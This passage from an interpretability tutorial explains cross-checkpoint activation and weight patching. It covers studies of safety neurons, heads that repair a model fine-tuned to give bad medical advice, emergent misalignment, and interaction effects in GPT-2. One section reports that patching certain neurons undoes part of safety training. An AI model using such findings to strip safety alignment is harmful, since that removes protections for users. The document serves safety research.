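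It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the existing heads. Only 27 of Goat-7B's 68 Value Fetchers are among the 40 in Llama-7B's circuit, so at least 29 of the 56 that Prakash and colleagues patched came from outside the base model's group. The patch therefore combines better outputs from the old heads with outputs from new ones. The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning added components, and argue that these do the same work as the old ones. Part of the increase from 40 to 68 may also be an artifact of the search, because path patching has no natural cutoff and the researchers started from 90 heads in Llama-7B but 200 in Goat-7B.

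The score of 0.77 in the table is harder to explain. Llama-7B achieved it with its own weights and activations, after the researchers had averaged out every head outside the Goat-7B circuit. This recovers 11 of the 16 points by which Goat-7B beats the base model. The researchers suspect that some of the averaged-out heads interfere with the right answer. If so, fine-tuning may have improved accuracy partly by reducing this interference, rather than by strengthening the heads that help. The effect was much smaller with FLoat-7B's circuit, which brought Llama-7B only to 0.69.

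Later work broadly supports these findings but complicates the idea of "the same mechanism". *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) examines a circuit in GPT-2, a small model, that picks the right name to end a sentence. Fine-tuning on the task strengthened the circuit's existing heads and turned some backup heads into regular members of the circuit. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same four groups of heads in CodeLlama-13B and compared the heads that handle "The peach is in Box 1" with those that handle "Put the watch into Box 1". The two circuits share almost no Structure Readers, yet the researchers could exchange these heads between the circuits with less loss than any other group. Two circuits can therefore share a function without sharing heads, and a list of common heads is weak evidence about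 function unless tests like the ones on Llama-7B accompany it.

### Carrier and source

As in the earlier example of two heads in sequence, the Value Fetchers could carry the whole improvement without any change to their own weights, because their output also depends on their input. Write h0 and h1 for the function that the head computes with base and fine-tuned weights, and x0 and x1 for the input it receives in each model. Then M0 = h0(x0), M1 = h1(x1), and

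M1 - M0 = [h1(x0) - h0(x0)] + [h0(x1) - h0(x0)] + rest

The first bracket is the change due to the head's own weights, and the second is the change due to its input. The rest appears only when both have changed. Suppose a head just multiplies its input by its weight, and training raises the weight from 2 to 3 and the input from 1 to 2. The output rises from 2 to 6. Of this increase of 4, the new weight alone accounts for 1, the new input alone for 2, and the combination for the remaining 1. An activation patch inserts the value 6, and would insert the same value if the weight had stayed at 2 and the input had risen to 3.

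A component can be the source of a learned change, meaning that its own weights produce the change, or a carrier that transmits it. In the Llama-7B experiment, accuracy rose when the Value Fetchers kept their base weights but received better positional information from the patched Transmitters. Some of the Value Fetchers' improvement therefore probably came from upstream, which would make them at least partly carriers. Prakash and colleagues speculated that both the added components and better encoding in the shared ones contributed, but did not measure how much each did.

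Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, looked for sources by swapping weights token by token. They fine-tuned four models on synthetic texts about invented films, then asked who starred alongside a given actor. As each model read the question, they used fine-tuned weights at some tokens and pretrained weights at the others. Using fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy, while using them everywhere except those tokens recovered almost none. These two runs and those of the two unmodified models complete the set of four, and they show that the recovered fraction for this pair of locations is close to 100% in both directions.

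In every model but GPT-2 XL, restoring pretrained weights at the last token alone removed almost all of the new knowledge, while using fine-tuned weights only at that token brought back just part of it. The difference between these two effects is an interaction between what the model adds while it reads the name and what it retrieves at the last token.

### Weight Patching

Sun and colleagues' Weight Patching replaces the weights of a single head or neuron in the base model with those from the instruction-tuned model. It keeps the prompt fixed and computes the same kind of recovered fraction as for an activation patch. In the example above, the head then has the new weight and the old input, so its output is 3 instead of 6.

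For a neuron, the method replaces the weights that determine when it fires and the vector it writes to the residual stream. For a head, it replaces the query weights, which help determine where the head attends, and the output weights. It leaves out the key and value weights because several heads share them in many recent models, and replacing them would alter all of those heads. A head that training changed mainly through its keys or values will therefore get too low a score.

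Sun and colleagues compared weight patching with aligned-to-base activation patching in three pairs of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were six simple instructions, such as writing only in capital letters or using no commas. For the capital-letters task, activation patching gave high scores mostly to attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them. Weight patching favored neurons in early layers, and the components the two methods identified overlapped little. The researchers suggest that training wrote the response to an instruction into the early neurons, and that the middle heads collect this signal and pass it on.

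To test this explanation, they traced which early neurons feed the 20 heads that activation patching had ranked highest. In the 3-billion-parameter pair, an average of 35% of the traced neurons were also on the weight-patching list across the six tasks. For the best-matching head, the average was 54%. That model has about 229,000 neurons, so chance would produce almost no overlap. But the two lists aren't fully independent, because the tracing score multiplies each weight's change in training by a gradient, much like the shortcut they use to estimate weight-patching scores.

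Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest, while approximating the effects with gradients took less than half a minute. The two methods agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the smallest model but 49% in the largest, so ranking a large model's neurons by gradients alone gives only a rough guide.

Sun and colleagues also copied the weights of the top 5% of components into the base models. Components chosen by weight patching restored more instruction following than those chosen by activation patching. This result is useful for anyone who wants to transfer a skill, but the test favors weight patching because it repeats the operation used to produce that method's ranking.

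A low weight-patching score doesn't prove that a component is only a carrier. Suppose training raises a signal in an early layer from 0 to 1, and a later head's weight on that signal from 0 to 2. The head's output is 2 with both changes, but 0 with only one or neither. Patching the head's activation could recover the entire behavior, while patching its weight would recover nothing, even though the behavior depends on that new weight. Restoring the head's base weight in the instruction-tuned model would reveal the dependence, since the output would drop from 2 to 0.

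## Small sets of neurons or heads that restore most of a behavior

In the entity-tracking experiment, the right answer was a single word. Researchers have also used cross-model patching to study behaviors that are visible only in a whole answer, such as giving dangerous advice. In several of these experiments, patching a few percent of a model's neurons or heads restored most of the difference between two checkpoints.

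### Safety neurons

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an early claim that patching about 5% of the neurons restores 90% of the safety performance. For Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters, they used the base model, an SFT version trained on conversations, and a version trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer harmless replies. Their training method only multiplied each neuron's activation by a learned factor and left the neuron's other weights unchanged, so an activation probably means much the same in all three versions.

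To rank the neurons, they had the SFT model answer 200 prompts from a harmlessness dataset. Both the SFT and the DPO model then read those answers, and each neuron got a change score:

change score = √(average of (a_SFT - a_DPO)²)

Here a is the neuron's activation at one generated token, and the average is over all generated tokens. The researchers used the term "safety neurons" for the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons. They make up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

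A patch at the prompt alone might fade over a long answer, so the researchers repeated it at every token:

1. The DPO model reads the prompt and everything written so far, and the researchers save the activations of its safety neurons.
2. The recipient reads the same text with those activations in place of its own, and produces the next token.
3. The researchers add that token to the text and start again.

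Both models therefore receive the same text, even when they would have generated different answers. The mediator becomes a rule for computing activations from whatever text the patched model has generated, rather than a fixed value. A patch that changes the first few words can also change the rest of the answer, because both models then process those changed words.

A separate model gave each answer a cost, with lower costs for safer answers. These are the average costs on BeaverTails, a set of questions that invite harmful answers, with the recovered fractions they imply:

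| Recipient | Unpatched | Patched | DPO model | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 2.2 | -7.2 | -11.8 | 67% |
| Llama 2, SFT | -2.4 | -12.0 | -11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral, base | -1.6 | -9.4 | -13.5 | 66% |
| Mistral, SFT | -7.6 | -13.3 | -13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma, base | 1.1 | -8.1 | -13.6 | 63% |
| Gemma, SFT | -8.2 | -12.6 | -13.6 | 81% |

The 90% figure holds for the SFT versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. For Gemma it holds only as a ratio of final scores (-12.6 is 93% of -13.6), and by that ratio the SFT model already had 60% of the DPO model's safety before any patch. The base models recover about two thirds, perhaps because the ranking compared SFT with DPO and could miss neurons that had already changed during SFT. A later version of the paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, extends the claim of over 90% to "various red-teaming benchmarks", but in the 2024 results the SFT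 models recover only 71% to 82% on HarmBench and on a collection of jailbreak prompts.

Patching random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect on safety. Patching blocks of 20,000 neurons had less effect the further down the ranking they came from. These results rule out the possibility that any 20,000 neurons would work, but the controls are easy to pass because most neurons barely changed. In Llama 2, fewer than 900 of roughly 350,000 neurons had a change score above 0.1, so patching random neurons mostly replaces values with nearly identical ones. A harder control would be to patch neurons that changed just as much for an unrelated reason.

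Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that safety alignment relies on these neurons. But the patches in the table all run from the DPO model into a less safe one, so they measure a PIE and don't test whether the neurons are necessary. The closest evidence on necessity comes from another experiment in the paper, on about 15,000 neurons that ranked high for both safety and helpfulness. Patching these from a helpfulness-trained model into the safety-trained one raised the cost score by 9.7 in Llama 2, 7.4 in Mistral and 2.8 in Gemma. Patching these neurons can thus undo some of the safety training, although a donor trained to be helpful may increase compliance more than the SFT model would.

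### Seventeen heads and bad medical advice

A 2026 experiment used patching to repair a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned with LoRA to give bad medical advice. The donor was the original, "clean" model, which takes the place of the base model in the formulas. This is therefore a base-to-aligned patch, and R is TIE / TE.

The search covered all 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP neurons, for a total of 1,008 units. The researcher kept the 200 units that LoRA had changed most, patched each alone, and scored the model on multiple-choice medical questions. The researcher then ran a greedy search over the best units, adding one at a time and keeping it only if it improved the medical score without lowering the model's score on science questions too much. The final set contained 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices.

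The patched model then wrote answers to 36 new medical questions. A language model judged them without knowing which condition had produced which answer.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe | R, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 | 0% |
| With 17 clean heads | 27 | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| With three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 | 74% |
| With an instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 | 26% |
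| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 | 100% |

The recovered fraction R is (27 - 3) / (30 - 3) = 24/27, or 89%. Counting unsafe answers instead gives 28/28, or 100%. These figures are rough because there were only 36 questions. A 95% confidence interval for 27 out of 36 runs from about 21 to 31, which puts R between roughly two thirds and slightly over 100%, even before accounting for error in the other two counts. In a repeat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 14 units raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30. The clean model gave 24, so the recovered fraction is 76%.

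As a baseline, prompting the model with three example answers recovers 74% without any access to its internals, though it leaves nine unsafe answers where the patch leaves one. This doesn't mean that the examples make up 74% of the mechanism behind safe advice. The patch's 89% is stronger evidence about the heads, because it comes from changing them directly, but it also measures how much of the behavior is recovered, not the heads' share of the mechanism.

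### Five heads in three misaligned models

Emergent misalignment is a broad worsening of a model's behavior after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) produced it in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by training them on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. They wanted to know whether the three models rely on the same heads.

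They computed a direction in each model's residual stream by taking the average difference between the model's states on misaligned and aligned answers. They then copied 368 heads, one at a time, from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far each head turned the original's state toward that direction. They kept the five heads with the largest effect from each model for the next test. Three heads were in the top five for all three models.

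The researchers then tested the opposite direction by replacing the outputs of each fine-tuned model's five heads with the original model's as the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. The percentages below are the share of answers, out of 144 per condition, that a judge model rated misaligned but coherent. The figure for random heads is the average of ten sets.

| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
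| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Lowest possible R | 41% | 75% | 73% |

The last row assumes that the original model never gives a misaligned answer on these prompts. If it sometimes does, the total effect is smaller and R is higher. The 144 answers came from only nine prompts, so the results are uncertain, especially the medical one. Its reduction was 10.6 percentage points larger than the reduction from random heads, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2.

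Haseeb and Tahir also exchanged the three shared heads between the fine-tuned models. Their score was how much more probable a model finds a fixed misaligned answer than a fixed aligned one, averaged over tokens on a log scale. They computed

transfer ratio = (score with donor's heads - score with original's heads) / (score with own heads - score with original's heads)

The average ratio ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the finance model, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical model. Its denominator is the effect of three heads, which is only part of the total effect of fine-tuning. A ratio of 1.19 therefore means that the sports heads had a slightly larger effect than the medical model's own heads, and does not measure how much of the misalignment those heads explain. On one of the nine prompts, the shared heads made the misaligned answer less likely in all three models. The ratio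 was still positive there because the donor heads also made that answer less likely.

These experiments support the claim that changing a small set of activations is sufficient to change the behavior a great deal in the direction tested. Patching in safety neurons from a DPO model makes an SFT model safer, and patching in heads from an original model makes a harmful fine-tune safer. This is enough for someone who wants to edit a model, but it does not imply that the set carries out 89% of the behavior and the rest of the network 11%.

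### What the other components can do

If the 17 heads had an 89% share, patching all the other components would recover only 11%. Patching the heads in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model into the clean one, would test this. For the safety neurons, the same test would patch SFT activations into the DPO model. The researchers did not report this test for either set.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier explanation that DPO mainly quiets a few "toxic neurons", and found that most of the effect was outside that set. Setting the 256 most toxic neurons of four pretrained models to their average activation after DPO recovered only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The paper then patched four non-overlapping groups, which together contain the roughly half of all MLP neurons whose output had moved away from toxicity. This recovered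 85% of the drop in Llama-3.1-8B, 94% in Gemma-2-2B, 117% in Mistral-7B and 121% in GPT-2 Medium.

Different small sets of neurons can produce the same effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). He patched 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the first step, whose answer is Simba. This changed the preferred answer to the intermediate one in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, he found two subsets with no neurons in common that each changed the answer on their own. These patches were between prompts within a single model, but the same redundancy could also occur in patches between two checkpoints.

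A set may not be unique even if its complement fails. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two sets of connections in GPT-2, either of which is enough for the model to choose the right name to end a sentence with 100% accuracy when all other connections are set to zero. The sets have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. Yet when the researchers removed only one set, accuracy was about 46%, slightly below chance for two names. The complement of the smaller set fails even though it contains 1,193 of the larger set's connections. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal or the many other connections interfere. The researchers found the second set only because they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first.

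### Choosing the set and then scoring it

A search picks the components with the highest measured effects, and some of those measurements are high by luck. Suppose none of 1,008 components has any effect, and each measured effect is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. The top 17 will still average about 0.25 logits and seem to contribute more than 4 logits in total. On new questions, the measured effects of the same 17 would average about zero.

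The medical experiment avoided most of this problem by using new questions and a different readout for the final test. Haseeb and Tahir likewise ranked heads by an internal direction on 50 prompts and judged answers to nine other prompts. Chen, Wang and colleagues ranked safety neurons by changes in activation rather than effects on safety. But they chose 20,000 neurons after seeing that this number recovered over 90% on BeaverTails, so the BeaverTails fractions may be somewhat inflated.

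A search can pick components that raise the score for the wrong reason, and testing them on new questions does not solve this problem. The 17 heads raised the medical score by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for random units, but they also raised the score on unrelated science questions by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for random units. Some of the medical gain may therefore come from a general shift toward right answers.

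Yavuz set 12 selected neurons in a small Qwen model to zero, which reduced its preference for the right capital city by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. The neurons therefore affected the behavior but carried nothing specific to the question. The equivalent control for two checkpoints would be to patch in the donor's activations from a different prompt. Yang and colleagues came close to this by patching in averages over all prompts, so the large recoveries in their study can't depend on what DPO made the neurons compute about each particular prompt.

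The selected set can also depend on the data. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran several published methods for finding safety-related parameters on ten datasets each. For a method that selects neurons, the neurons chosen on all ten datasets made up 48% to 62% of those chosen on at least one. After they removed neurons that also mattered for harmless requests, the figure fell to between 14% and 19%. Requiring agreement across ten datasets is strict, but many of the consistently chosen neurons evidently also mattered for harmless requests. Chen, Wang and colleagues reported over 95% overlap for their safety neurons, but they compared training runs with different random seeds, which does not test whether the set depends on the data.

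*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) describes a search, for models that process images and text, that guards against both chance results and redundancy. It compares each candidate neuron with 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, and limits the expected proportion of false positives among those it accepts. It then repeats the whole search to expose backup neurons.

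### Judged answers and margins

Classifying each answer as safe or unsafe makes a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose that on some question a clean model scores the safe answer 6 logits above the unsafe one, and a fine-tuned model scores it 4 logits below. Replacing a set of heads shifts this margin by 5 logits in either model. One judge calls an answer safe if the margin is above 0, and a stricter judge requires a margin above 2.

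| | Margin | Safe if above 0 | Safe if above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | -4 | no | no |
| Fine-tuned model with clean heads | 1 | yes | no |
| Clean model with fine-tuned heads | 1 | yes | no |
| Clean model | 6 | yes | yes |
| R, clean heads into fine-tuned model | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| R, fine-tuned heads into clean model | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The heads account for half of the change in the margin in both directions, with no interaction. With the lenient judge, they recover all of the change in one direction and none in the other, and the strict judge reverses this. Over many questions with different margins, the judged rate changes more gradually, but the fractions the heads recover still depend on how many questions lie close to the threshold.

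The threshold also affects whether a set looks unique. In 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was below 4 logits, Yavuz found disjoint subsets that each changed the answer, compared with only 4 of the 13 cases where the margin was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact split is tentative. We would expect this pattern if many small subsets can push a model over a nearby threshold.

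In the medical experiment, the 17 heads gave the fine-tuned model an average multiple-choice margin of 14.2 logits, just over half the clean model's 25.6. Yet 27 of its written answers were safe, compared with 30 of the clean model's. The two measures also rank the prompts differently. The instruction to be safe produced a slightly larger margin than the three example answers (12.7 compared with 11.7), but fewer than half as many safe answers.

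Haseeb and Tahir's results show a similar gap. Setting the five selected heads to zero removed 23%, 50% and 38% of the preference for misaligned answers that fine-tuning had added in the medical, finance and sports models. In judged answers, replacing the same heads recovered at least 41%, 75% and 73%. The comparison is loose because the interventions and prompts differ.

The medical researcher found the opposite mismatch when trying to make the clean model harmful. Adding a single direction, the average difference between the two models' internal states, reduced the clean model's margin from 25.1 to -0.2, so by that measure it no longer preferred safe answers. But only two of its 15 written answers were unsafe, compared with none before the change and one when a random direction of the same size was added.

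## Why component effects do not add up: a circuit in GPT-2

Components can interact even when the outcome is a plain logit difference with no threshold. The most detailed measurements of this come from GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, on the task from the previous section in which the model picks a name to end a sentence. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In 2023 Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 heads. They knocked out whole groups of heads as well as single ones, so there is independent evidence of what most of the heads do.

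In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the PIE and the TIE of every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The second prompt in each pair had the same wording but three different names, so no name occurred twice, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". The score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one.

The experiment uses a single model, and the treatment is the choice of prompt. A head's PIE is the gain when the three-name run receives the head's output from the original prompt, as in an aligned-to-base patch. Its TIE is the loss when the original run receives the head's output from the three-name prompt, as in a base-to-aligned patch. The algebra of the four runs and the rule below for breaking down the effect of a set of components also apply to two checkpoints, but the measured values do not. The formula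 for the size of the interaction needs an extra term when the checkpoints' later layers differ.

### The recanting witness

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) works out when experiments can measure a treatment's effect along only some causal paths. Its example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Pneumonia and antibiotics both affect survival. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. The researcher must then use two values of pneumonia for the same patient, the value with AZT for its direct effect on survival and the value without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who gives one account and then changes it.

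They proved that no set of experiments can identify a path-specific effect when there is a recanting witness. The proof uses two models that give the same results in every experiment. In terms of the AZT example, a third of patients in both models get pneumonia without the drug, and two thirds get it with the drug. In the first model, a third get pneumonia only without AZT and the rest only with it. In the second, a third always get it, a third get it only with AZT, and a third never do. The path-specific effect, however, depends on how many patients would get pneumonia both with and without AZT, which is none in the first model and a third in the second.

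The problem affects only some paths. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a treatment that can affect the outcome directly, through a variable Z, through a mediator M, or through Z and then M. Under standard assumptions, researchers can identify the separate effects of the direct path and the path through M alone. For the two paths through Z, they can identify only the combined effect.

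The residual stream is a recanting witness for every head in a transformer, because it both feeds the head and bypasses it. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* explains that isolating the effect through a mediator requires such a variable to take its treated value on the path to the mediator and its untreated value on the path that bypasses it. A patch does this by computing the head's output from one version of the stream while the bypass carries the other.

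Researchers can still measure the effect, since they can run the network both ways. But the later layers receive a mixture of the two versions, and their response to the head's output can depend on which version of the stream comes with it. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception, in which path-specific effects are identifiable despite a recanting witness. How much the mixture matters in a transformer therefore depends on how nonlinear the later layers are.

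### Distance and curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let M0 and M1 be the head's two outputs, and B0 and B1 the two values of the bypass. A single function Ψ converts their sum into the score. The four runs are then the values of Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram, and

INT = (M1 - M0)ᵀ H (B1 - B0)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. The superscript T makes the first vector a row, so the product is a single number.

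We can derive the formula by moving the head's output gradually from M0 to M1. The score changes by the PIE if the bypass stays at B0 and by the TIE if it stays at B1. Their difference, INT, arises because the slope of Ψ in the head's direction changes as the bypass moves from B0 to B1. A second derivative measures that change, and integrating it over the parallelogram gives the formula.

For example, let Ψ(z) = z², whose second derivative is 2 everywhere. If the head's output rises from 1 to 3 and the bypass from 0 to 4, the formula gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. Calculating the interaction directly from the four scores also gives 49 - 9 - 25 + 1 = 16. If Ψ bent downward instead, as it does when extra signal has less and less effect, the interaction would be negative.

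The formula also gives an upper bound:

|INT| ≤ ‖M1 - M0‖ × ‖B1 - B0‖ × K

The double bars denote a vector's length, and K is the largest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram. The interaction is small if either the head's output or the bypass barely changes, or if the later layers are nearly affine between the runs.

For two checkpoints, write Ψ0 and Ψ1 for their later layers and D for the difference Ψ1 - Ψ0. Adding and subtracting the same two values of Ψ0 extends the formula to

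INT = (M1 - M0)ᵀ H (B1 - B0) + [D(B1 + M1) - D(B1 + M0)]

with H now taken from the base model. The new term is the amount by which the gap between the two sets of later layers changes when the head's output changes. If all the layers are affine, H is zero and only this term remains, which is the interaction from changed slopes derived earlier. The published bound therefore does not apply to two checkpoints. Even with an identical bypass in both, they can have a large interaction.

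Within one model, the bound predicts more interaction when the prompts are further apart. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads by PIE and by TIE and computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. The contrasting prompt has 01 in place of 32.

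| Task | Contrasting prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Names | The same names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A different word for the person | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year | Starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Names | Three different names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
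| Names | Three different names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | Starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The tasks differ in many ways, but the two rows on names in GPT-2 small differ only in the contrast, so they are the best evidence for an effect of the prompts. The correlation drops from 0.919 to 0.509 between them.

However, a closer contrast is not always better. With swapped names, both prompts contain a repeated name, so the contrast misses much of the computation that detects the repetition. The TIE ranking would then leave out all four of the circuit's induction heads, including one that ranks second with three different names. Someone comparing checkpoints can make the contrast closer only by choosing an intermediate checkpoint from the same training, which changes the question.

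Tracr is a compiler that builds small transformers from hand-written programs, and researchers use these transformers to test methods for finding circuits. It stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so most effects add. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component or input in 99 of 129 such programs. A method that passes tests on these models may still fail on a trained one.

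### Why the gender-bias study found little interaction

Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads roughly summed to the total effect, which they called surprising in such a nonlinear model. They explained it with a no-interaction condition, under which a head's indirect effect is the same whichever prompt the rest of the model is given. The two prompts in these tests differed only in a pronoun, as in "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and the same sentence with "he". Activations therefore moved only a short distance, so the bound allows only a small interaction.

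They also checked the condition by plotting one indirect effect against the other for every head and example. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variation, so the two effects agree well on average, with a fair amount of scatter. The heads' separate effects also came close to their joint effect, with a gap of 0.7% to 11.3% depending on the model.

By contrast, the effects of neurons did not add up in the study's other test, the change from "nurse" to "man" described earlier. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects summed to 4.0, while patching all of them together had an effect of 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2.

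Some of this gap may come from the score, which was the proportional change in the ratio of two probabilities. That ratio is the exponential of a logit difference, so effects that add in logits multiply in the ratio. Suppose ten neurons each raise the logit difference by 0.5, with no interaction on that scale. Each alone raises the ratio by 65%, an effect of 0.65, so the ten separate effects sum to 6.5. Together, the neurons multiply the ratio by 148, an effect of 147. In the pronoun test on GPT-2 small, the total effect was only a 25% rise in the ratio, and the exponential is nearly linear over that range. The no-interaction condition was a reasonable approximation for heads on those prompts, but that result doesn't justify assuming it for other components, prompts or scores.

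### Heads that matter in only one direction

The three-name contrast shows the circuit most completely. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9. Effects are in logits, and the last column can differ slightly from the sum of the two before it because of rounding.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | +2.575 | -2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | +1.085 | -1.558 | -0.473 |
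| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | +0.481 | -0.368 | +0.113 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | -0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | -1.614 | +0.365 | -1.249 |

Name Movers are attention heads that copy a name to the output. One of them, L9H9, has the largest pure indirect effect (PIE) of all 144 heads. Its total indirect effect (TIE), measured by replacing its output in the original run, is only 0.294 logits, so its PIE is almost nine times its TIE.

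Part of the reason is probably L10H7, a head that pushes the intact model away from the right answer, lowering the score by 1.25 logits. With all three Name Movers patched out, it raises the score by 0.27 logits. Removing a Name Mover thus also reduces L10H7's negative effect, which offsets part of the loss.

Wang and colleagues had also found eight backup heads, which contribute noticeably once the Name Movers are removed. Only four of them behave like Name Movers. These four rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by TIE. Masking by the Name Movers does not seem to explain the drop for three of the four, because patching out the Name Movers changed their TIE by at most 0.02 logits. Backup was clearest in two other heads. L10H2 went from +0.05 to +0.31, and L11H2 switched from harming the answer (-0.36) to helping it (+0.24). A negative interaction between a head and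 the rest of the model therefore doesn't show which other heads, if any, it backs up.

Nine heads in the earlier layers, including L5H5, show the reverse pattern. They detect that a name has occurred twice and pass its position to the S-Inhibition heads, which make the Name Movers attend less to that name. All nine are among the top 26 heads by TIE, but only L5H5 is among the top 26 by PIE, ranking 19th. Their outputs are useful only if the other parts of the circuit are also responding to a repeated name, and the three-name prompt has no repeated name.

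L9H9 thus resembles the redundant component in the earlier invented scores, and L5H5 resembles the synergistic one. A search that patches between two checkpoints in only one direction could likewise miss one of these two kinds of component.

These averages are precise because they cover 1,000 pairs, but the effect on any one prompt can be far from the average. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

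### From single components to sets

Patching several components together adds another kind of interaction. In the later-year task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of early MLPs in GPT-2 small with their averages over the contrasting prompts. Replacing the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and replacing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum. This excess is the cross-interaction of the two MLPs. It is positive here because each can partly compensate for the other, so replacing one lowers the score more when the other is already replaced.

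Components that work in sequence tend to have a negative cross-interaction. L5H5 sends information to L8H6, and their TIEs are 1.082 and 1.214. Their cross-interaction is -0.503, so patching both causes a loss of about 1.79 logits, less than the 2.30 that their TIEs add up to. Patching L8H6 does less additional damage once L5H5 has stopped sending it the right information.

For a set C of any size, the rule is

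loss from patching C = sum of the TIEs in C + sum of the cross-interactions in C

Every pair of components, every group of three, and so on up to the whole set has its own cross-interaction. The cross-interaction is the part of the group's joint loss that remains after subtracting all the effects of smaller groups within it. This way of accounting for the scores of patched runs does not depend on where the patched values come from, so it holds for base-to-aligned patches. It also holds for aligned-to-base patches, with PIEs in place of TIEs and gains in place of losses.

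The TIEs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for the circuit's 26 heads sum to 5.66 logits, of which 3.51 is PIE and 2.15 is interaction between individual heads and the rest of the model. Patching all 26 heads together lowers the score by only 4.75 logits, so the cross-interactions sum to -0.91. This sum has about 67 million terms, many of which may cancel.

A stranger result came from patching every head in the model, which lowered the score by 3.68 logits, less than patching the circuit alone. The same was true on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Treating the circuit and the other 118 heads as two large components gives

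| | Loss in logits |
|---|---|
| Circuit alone | 4.75 |
| Other heads alone | 1.44 |
| Cross-interaction | -2.52 |
| All heads | 3.68 |

(The figures differ by 0.01 because of rounding.) Patching the other heads lowers the score by 1.44 logits when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already patched. The same heads help the model when the circuit works and push it toward the wrong name when the circuit is patched. Patching the circuit alone produces 129% of the joint loss, and patching the other heads alone produces 39%. The measurements do not determine how to divide the cross-interaction between the two groups, although a researcher can adopt a rule for doing so, such as Shapley values.

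This is a problem for any search that ranks components by their separate effects and patches the best ones together. The greedy search for the 17 medical-advice heads reduced the problem by measuring each new head alongside those already chosen. But a greedy search can still miss two components that have a large effect together but none separately.

### Testing whether a head's effect carries over

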